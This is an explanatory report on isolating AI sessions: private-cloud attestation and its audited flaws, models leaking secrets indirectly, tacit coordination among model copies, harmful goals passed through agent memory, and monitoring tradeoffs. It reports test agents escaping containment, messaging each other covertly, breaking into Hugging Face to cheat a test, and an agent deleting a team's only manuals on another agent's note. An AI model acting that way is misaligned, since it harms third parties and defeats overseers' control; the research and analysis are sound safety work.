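Attestation identifies the software but does not show that it is harmless. A program that copied every message to Meta would pass all six steps if Meta had entered the program in the log. But the log entry would leave evidence, and researchers who obtained the program could find the copying, so Meta could not easily run it in secret.

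These systems also try to hide who is asking. The phone uses an anonymous token to prove that it belongs to a genuine user, and a relay run by another company removes the phone's IP address. This makes it hard for an insider who controls one server to steer a particular person's requests to that server.

### Three private clouds

Apple, Google and Meta have each built a system of this kind. Google's *Private AI Compute* describes how Google's system is used for suggestions and summaries of recordings on Pixel phones. WhatsApp uses Meta's system, Private Processing, to summarise messages. PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* reports that WhatsApp also uses it for private conversations with Meta's assistant.

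| | Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Google's Private AI Compute | WhatsApp's Private Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | Nobody but the user can read a request, including Apple's staff, and the server keeps nothing | The same privacy as processing on the phone | Messages do not become available to Meta, WhatsApp or anyone else |
| Who checks the server | The user's device, against a public log | Google's own systems, on the device's behalf | The user's phone, against Cloudflare's log |
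| Who can examine the software | Anyone can examine the released programs, but Apple publishes only part of the source code | Google publishes hashes; in November 2025 it was still planning to let experts inspect the attestation | Eligible researchers can examine the programs, but not the models or their standing instructions |

Google's arrangement requires the most trust. A user's device recognises a fixed Google key, and a central Google system decides which servers may use it. Anderson and colleagues concluded that the design strongly protects against a rogue employee, and that user data would stay protected "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides" otherwise. They considered this dependence on Google unavoidable because Google designs the chips that process the data.

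Apple has a similar kind of control. The security company Trail of Bits warned in its assessment *PCC* (2024) that attestation gives users only limited guarantees when Apple effectively owns the keys behind it. In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that it would also run the system in Google's data centres, on NVIDIA and Intel hardware. Attestation there depends on at least two independent suppliers for the components that could leak user data, which makes it harder for any one company to cheat. Apple planned to phase in the protections over a summer preview, so the earliest users did not have all of them.

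WhatsApp divides the work among the most companies. AMD makes the processor, Cloudflare keeps the log, and Fastly runs the relay. But Meta still writes the software, and its threat model excludes collusion with the hardware makers.

Some information leaves Meta's sealed servers by design. If the model needs current information, it sends a web search in plain text to Meta's ordinary systems, which pass it to a search company. Meta limits each search to 100 characters, allows up to five searches per prompt, does not link searches to the user, and lets people turn searching off. These measures protect individuals better than they protect secrets shared by a group. If an employee of Harrow Freight asked about the merger and the model searched for both companies' names, the search could reveal the plan without identifying the employee. Some features also send requests directly to the chosen server,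 which may show Meta the user's IP address.

### What audits and attacks found

Trail of Bits examined WhatsApp's system before its launch and found 28 problems, eight of them serious. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains how some of them defeated attestation. The server loaded some configuration files after the processor had calculated the hash. A malicious insider at Meta could have used those files to make the server run hostile code, and users' phones would still have accepted the server.

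The attestation report also lacked the random number in step 3. An attacker who broke into one server once could have kept its report and keys, set up a fake server elsewhere, and received messages from every phone that connected to it. Meta fixed both faults. It fully resolved 16 of the 28 problems, partly resolved four, and left eight minor ones unresolved. A second audit, by NCC Group, brought the total to 49, according to heise online's *Writing Help*.

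Two other findings in Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) concerned anonymity. Meta could have identified a user by giving them an encryption key that nobody else had. Meta has Fastly distribute the keys to prevent this.

Apple's system had a flaw similar to the one in WhatsApp's configuration files. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), an entry in the public register of software vulnerabilities, states that an attacker in a privileged network position might have been able to obtain sensitive information. Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes* reports that a specially made archive could place files on a server during startup and redirect the server's internal records to an outside machine. Those records included which app had made a request, how long the prompt was and how long the reply took, but the article does not mention the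 text of any prompt.

The altered server still passed attestation, because the hash did not cover the files that had changed its behaviour. Apple fixed the flaw and paid the researcher $150,000. The researcher had demonstrated the flaw only in Apple's simulated research environment, and it is not known to have been used to steal data.

Dittmar and colleagues found smaller departures from Apple's published design. Apple's servers accepted some "one-time" tokens between two and five times, and skipped a signature check that appears in the source code. More important for pooling, the server that processes a request receives enough information to link that request to others from the same device, and this link could be used to combine their data. The risk is limited because only the processing server receives this information, Apple spreads requests over many servers, and each server is supposed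 to delete what it has processed.

The same researchers also ran a simple test of non-interference, checking whether earlier requests affected later replies, and found no sign that they did. Such a test can detect a memory that influences the model, but not a hidden log that nobody has used yet.

Google's audit found that precise timing might let an attacker match a user to a request despite the relay. Anderson and colleagues rated this hard to exploit, and Google replied that traffic from many users hides the pattern. The audit took 100 working days but did not cover the phone apps or the AMD-based platform that some of the servers run on.

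Sealed hardware in general remains vulnerable to physical access. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* describes an attack called TEE.fail, in which the attacker used a genuine attestation report from their own graphics chip to make an unprotected chip look sealed. A user's chat could then be processed without protection while the attestation appeared valid. Such an attack is far more practical for a data centre operator than for a remote hacker.

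### Why telling a model to keep a secret is not isolation

A developer can put private information in a model's context and instruct the model not to reveal it, but the instruction cannot guarantee non-interference, which would require each reply to be equally likely whatever the private information was. The instruction and the private information are both part of the text that determines the probability of every word in the reply.

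In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight commercial models a secret number to protect. All eight refused every direct request for it. The researchers then gave the models ordinary, unrelated tasks and trained a small model to guess the number from the replies. They chose the training numbers themselves, so they knew the right answers.

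The small model recovered two-digit numbers every time from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It recovered 82% of four-digit numbers from Claude, whereas random guessing would succeed once in 10,000 attempts. Two of the eight models, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, leaked nothing detectable at four digits or more.

Fairoze and colleagues attribute the leak largely to avoidance. A model that must keep a 7 secret may use fewer 7s when it invents sample data, which makes the digit possible to infer. Stricter instructions can therefore increase the leak. Guesses about Claude's secret digits were no better than chance when the instruction was short, but were right 64% of the time when it was a long confidentiality policy.

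These are best-case results for the attacker, who had to know the number's length. The instruction also had to identify what the model was protecting, since a general request for discretion gave the small model nothing to detect. Personal facts in a user's memory leaked less. At a false-alarm rate of 2.4%, the researchers' method detected 14% of the facts it was looking for, compared with 8.2% for a model that read the replies for hints.

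Holtzman and West found a similar effect in stories in *Can You Keep a Secret?* (May 2026). They gave each model a secret word, told it not to mention or hint at the word, and asked for a short story. A second model then saw two stories and had to choose the one written with a particular secret. It was right up to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, although the secret word never appeared in any story. For example, a model hiding the word "lighthouse" wrote about an old man climbing a spiral staircase to polish a great lens.

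When told to avoid everything associated with the word, most of the models wrote conspicuously about something else. For Claude Opus 4.6, the second model's accuracy fell to 25%, so a reader who always picked the story it didn't choose would have been right 75% of the time. The stronger instruction did make the exact word much harder to name, with correct answers falling from 45 in 210 attempts to 2. Short jokes leaked nothing, mostly because the models told the same few jokes whatever the secret was.

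This kind of leak matters when someone other than the secret's owner reads the reply, such as when an assistant writes an email for its user or works from memory that several people share. Checking replies for the secret itself would miss the leak, because the secret never appears in them. The reliable protection is to keep the information out of the context, so the system has to check who owns a note in shared memory before the model reads it.

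## Isolation as a safety control, and what it hides

Keeping private information out of a model's context also limits what the model itself can do with it. An instance that sees only one session can't combine the four conversations about the Harrow Freight merger, carry out a plan over several months, or leave messages for other instances.

These limits would hold even if a model had harmful goals that nobody had noticed. However, isolation does not prevent harm within a single session. Across sessions, instances with the same weights can still act alike without communicating, and information can still travel between them through files, tools and documents.

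### Acting alike without communicating

Two people who have to meet in Paris but can't contact each other may both go to the Eiffel Tower. Economists call such an obvious choice a focal point. Copies of one model are good at finding focal points because they have the same training.

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues gave people and 16 language models open-ended tasks, such as naming a city. When matching answers earned a reward, two separate copies of a model matched 72% of the time on average, compared with 31% for two people. When different answers earned the reward, the copies still matched 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for people. Pairs of different models showed the same pattern more weakly.

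In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) found that models often coordinated at least as well as people, especially within one model family. But the models did badly when the obvious answer depended on culture or on common sense about numbers, and longer reasoning did not help.

Shared text can lead copies of a model to make the same choice even when the group would do better if their choices differed. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), four separate copies of a model each decided whether to take part in an activity. The group did best if about a third took part. If the copies had chosen independently, all four would have made the same decision in 19% of groups for GPT-6 Sol and 22% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. When all four saw the same random identifier,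 unrelated to the task, they made the same decision in 91% and 88% of groups. Telling the copies to choose randomly and independently reduced these rates only to 61% and 69%.

Instances can't pass news between sessions just by acting alike, so one that has learned of the merger can't tell the others about it this way. The greater danger is a fault in the weights, which affects every session at once. If a new version of a model gave bad advice about combining two medicines, isolation would not stop it from giving the same advice to everyone who asked. All three experiments used simple choices, and none tested copies that were trying to avoid oversight.

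### Goals that pass from one session to the next

Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, tested whether an agent could pass a harmful goal to a later session. A prompt gave an agent such a goal in a session where the agent could not carry it out. A second session then began with ordinary instructions and an unrelated task, and only the first agent's memory notes carried over. In one scenario, the first agent considered a folder dangerous but had no permission to delete it. The second agent had permission, followed the note, and deleted a team's only copy of its operating manuals.

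The experiment covered 20 scenarios and 11 models, though the overall rates exclude Claude Fable 5 because its provider's safety filters blocked most of the tests. The second agent carried out the goal in 58% of runs when the first agent's prompt stated the goal, and in 18% when the prompt described only values. Without either prompt, no agent pursued the goal.

Removing the memory feature did not fully solve the problem. Across the same 156 combinations of model and scenario, the goal succeeded in 71% of runs with no defence, 34% when another model screened each note, and 11% when the agents had no memory feature but could still save files. The screening model caught openly harmful notes more reliably than notes that resembled ordinary office policy.

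Some goals also lasted when Das and colleagues ran up to 100 unrelated sessions between the first agent and the second. In five of the eight tests in which the memory grew substantially, the goal remained almost as effective as before. It faded in the other three, which had the most harmful goals. In one of these, an intervening agent added a warning that the note was malicious, and the goal stopped working. Persistent memory can therefore pass on a correction as well as a harmful goal.

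The researchers searched automatically for prompts that produced the behaviour, so the success rates do not show how often it would happen in ordinary use. The 11% rate for file systems may be too low, because the researchers did not repeat the search after removing the memory feature.

Ordinary mistakes can also carry over between sessions. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tests what happens to a user's claim when saved files are the only link between two sessions. According to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, the notes sometimes stated the claim more confidently than the user had, and editing the notes made later sessions rely on the claim less.

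Users can also carry text from one conversation to another. An employee might paste an assistant's reply into a shared report that a colleague's assistant later reads. Separate accounts and sealed hardware would not prevent this, because the employee moved the text on purpose.

### When separate test runs made contact

The clearest real case occurred in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company meant the agents to work alone, but they found a way to exchange messages through a service they all used. Contact often began when one agent left a note as memory and another found it. The agents then pooled their discoveries and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to try to cheat on the test.

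METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the group reached milestones that single agents of similar ability probably could not have reached. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the others, and some refused to take part.

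The incident shows that isolation can fail and that the failure matters, because the agents could not have worked as a group without contact. But these agents had powerful tools and very difficult tasks, while an assistant answering a question about a lease has far fewer ways to reach another session.

A second case involved public websites. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes roughly 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and shared answers to their tasks. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. Researchers told Axios that better security alone would not prevent similar incidents.

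In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied how such behaviour might spread. They examined 14 publicly documented ways of running agent tests and confirmed that the default settings of one let information pass between nominally separate runs. In a separate experiment, they gave four models another agent's unfinished work, which was about to end in a prohibited action. The models took that action in 40% to 95% of cases, compared with 10% to 90% when asked for it directly and 0% to 5% on normal tasks. Each model attempted each of the 20 scenarios only once per condition, so the rates are rough.

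Wu and colleagues borrow a formula from epidemiology to connect the two findings. Suppose an agent with a harmful plan passes it to d other sessions before somebody stops it, and each adopts the plan with probability q. The average number of new cases from each case is

R = d × q.

If R is below 1, the plan eventually dies out, after reaching an average of 1/(1 − R) sessions, including the first. If q is 0.4, the lowest rate in the experiment, then with one contact per session R is 0.4 and the plan reaches about 1.7 sessions on average. With two contacts, R is 0.8 and it reaches five. With three, R is 1.2 and the plan could keep spreading. Isolation that blocks only some contacts can therefore still prevent a large outbreak. These totals are only illustrations, because the experiment did not measure d or observe a plan spreading through several sessions.

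### Misuse that no single session reveals

One agent's transcript could not have shown the scale of the Hugging Face attack. METR studied the message board together with about 1,300 transcripts, and relied on AI agents for much of the reading. A single transcript might still have been enough to raise the alarm. OpenAI found that its software for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but the company was not running it on these tests.

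People can also divide misuse into parts that look harmless. Tamkin and colleagues report that Anthropic's log-analysis tool found many accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Staff found that the accounts were automated and working together to produce spam, and removed them. The tool also found a group of accounts using the same elaborate prompt for sexual role-play, and others reselling access to Claude. Because the tool groups conversations by meaning, it caught some requests that a search for identical wording would have missed.

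The same problem arises in hacking. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed the Chinese state sponsored had used Claude in attempts to break into about thirty organisations. The attackers had divided the work into small tasks that seemed innocent on their own. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of abusive accounts since February 2024, but the number it missed is unknown.

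Comparing many sessions can also protect innocent users. Tamkin and colleagues used the tool to look for mistakes by Anthropic's automatic safety filters, and found that the filters had wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* characters, and had often missed translations of sexual material. Such errors are easier to notice and fix when they recur across many chats than when they are seen in a single chat.

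What a provider can still detect depends on the kind of isolation.

| Form of isolation | What the provider can still check | What it can no longer see |
|---|---|---|
| Separate contexts and memory stores | Every chat it has logged | Nothing, as long as it keeps the logs |
| No retention | Each message as it arrives | Connections between earlier and later sessions |
| Anonymous access | The text of each request | Whether 200 requests came from one person or 200 |
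| Sealed hardware | Whatever a checking program on the server reports | The text, and any pattern the program does not report |
| Processing on the device | Only what the device sends back | Almost all use of the assistant |

The first row shows that a provider can isolate instances from one another and still monitor them all. Privacy and monitoring conflict only when isolation also blocks the provider's access. Anthropic, for example, excludes some trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements from its safety analysis, so it would be unable to detect a pattern spread across their sessions.

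Using a language model as a monitor gives one system access to everyone's chats, which isolation between instances avoids. A monitor with the same weights as the models it checks might also make the same mistakes. Using a different company's model would reduce that risk but give that company's software access to the chats.

### Compromises between privacy and monitoring

One compromise is an automatic check that reads each session but reports very little. A yes-or-no answer contains at most one bit, and a score from 1 to 5 contains at most about 2.3, so neither could reproduce a conversation. The question has to stay fixed, because the answers to 20 different yes-or-no questions can distinguish about a million possibilities. The check could run inside sealed hardware. However, it would have missed the spam network, because each conversation would have received a "no".

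A provider that kept records for a short time could compare sessions and catch 200 accounts that sent similar requests in one afternoon, but not an operation that spread its requests over several months. In OpenAI's case, an agent left the first known note on 12 May, and the security alert that led to the discovery came on 19 July, 68 days later. If OpenAI had kept the records for only 30 days, investigators could not have traced how the contact began. Those were internal test records, but a slow operation by users would be hard to trace for the same reason.

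A provider can also let staff read chats only after software has flagged them. Anthropic does this when its tool finds a suspicious cluster, and it does not automatically ban accounts based on clusters alone. Most chats then remain unread, but the software's mistakes determine which innocent people lose their privacy. If it wrongly flagged 1 chat in 10,000, a service with a billion chats a day would send 100,000 innocent ones for review each day, some of which might be CVs full of personal details.

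An outside auditor could check whether staff obeyed limits on what they can search for. The auditor would need to see each search, the reason for it and the number of accounts it opened, but would seldom need to read the chats. The NSA's years of unnoticed violations show why the auditor must also understand what the software does automatically. METR's investigation shows that a company can give outsiders access to sensitive records, but OpenAI set the investigation's scope and could remove non-public information from the report. A regular audit would need access that the company could not withdraw.

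Separating safety work from product work would limit how the provider uses what it finds. Anthropic uses the same tool for both, with fewer privacy protections for safety investigations. With separate staff and storage, an investigator who came across the Harrow merger while looking for fraud could not pass it to a commercial team. But the same company would still control both systems, and a court could demand records from either.

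### How much monitoring is justified

The best argument for stronger isolation is that a system that can find a spam network can also find people organising a strike. A new owner or government could redirect it just by changing what it searches for. Nobody can misuse records that the provider never kept. Monitoring is also of limited use against the most capable attackers, who can divide their work among several providers or run an openly available model themselves. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that their tool is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. Weakening isolation might therefore remove protection from billions of private conversations mainly to catch careless offenders.

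Supporters of more monitoring can reply that the victims of an attack never agreed to the attacker's privacy settings. A provider that can't compare sessions might help with every stage of a break-in without anyone noticing. Isolation can also fail without the right people realising it. OpenAI acknowledges that in late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board, but the leaders who responded to a related security incident in early July did not know how significant this was. Without stored records, nobody could have reconstructed what happened.

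Monitoring is easier to justify for agents that can run code or change files than for ordinary conversations. Such agents caused the harm in the Hugging Face incident, and a record of an agent's commands usually reveals less about a person than a chat about an illness or a marriage. A provider could keep and compare records of agents' actions for longer while deleting ordinary chats sooner. Deleting chats sooner would make it harder to catch operations like the spam network, whose accounts needed only text.
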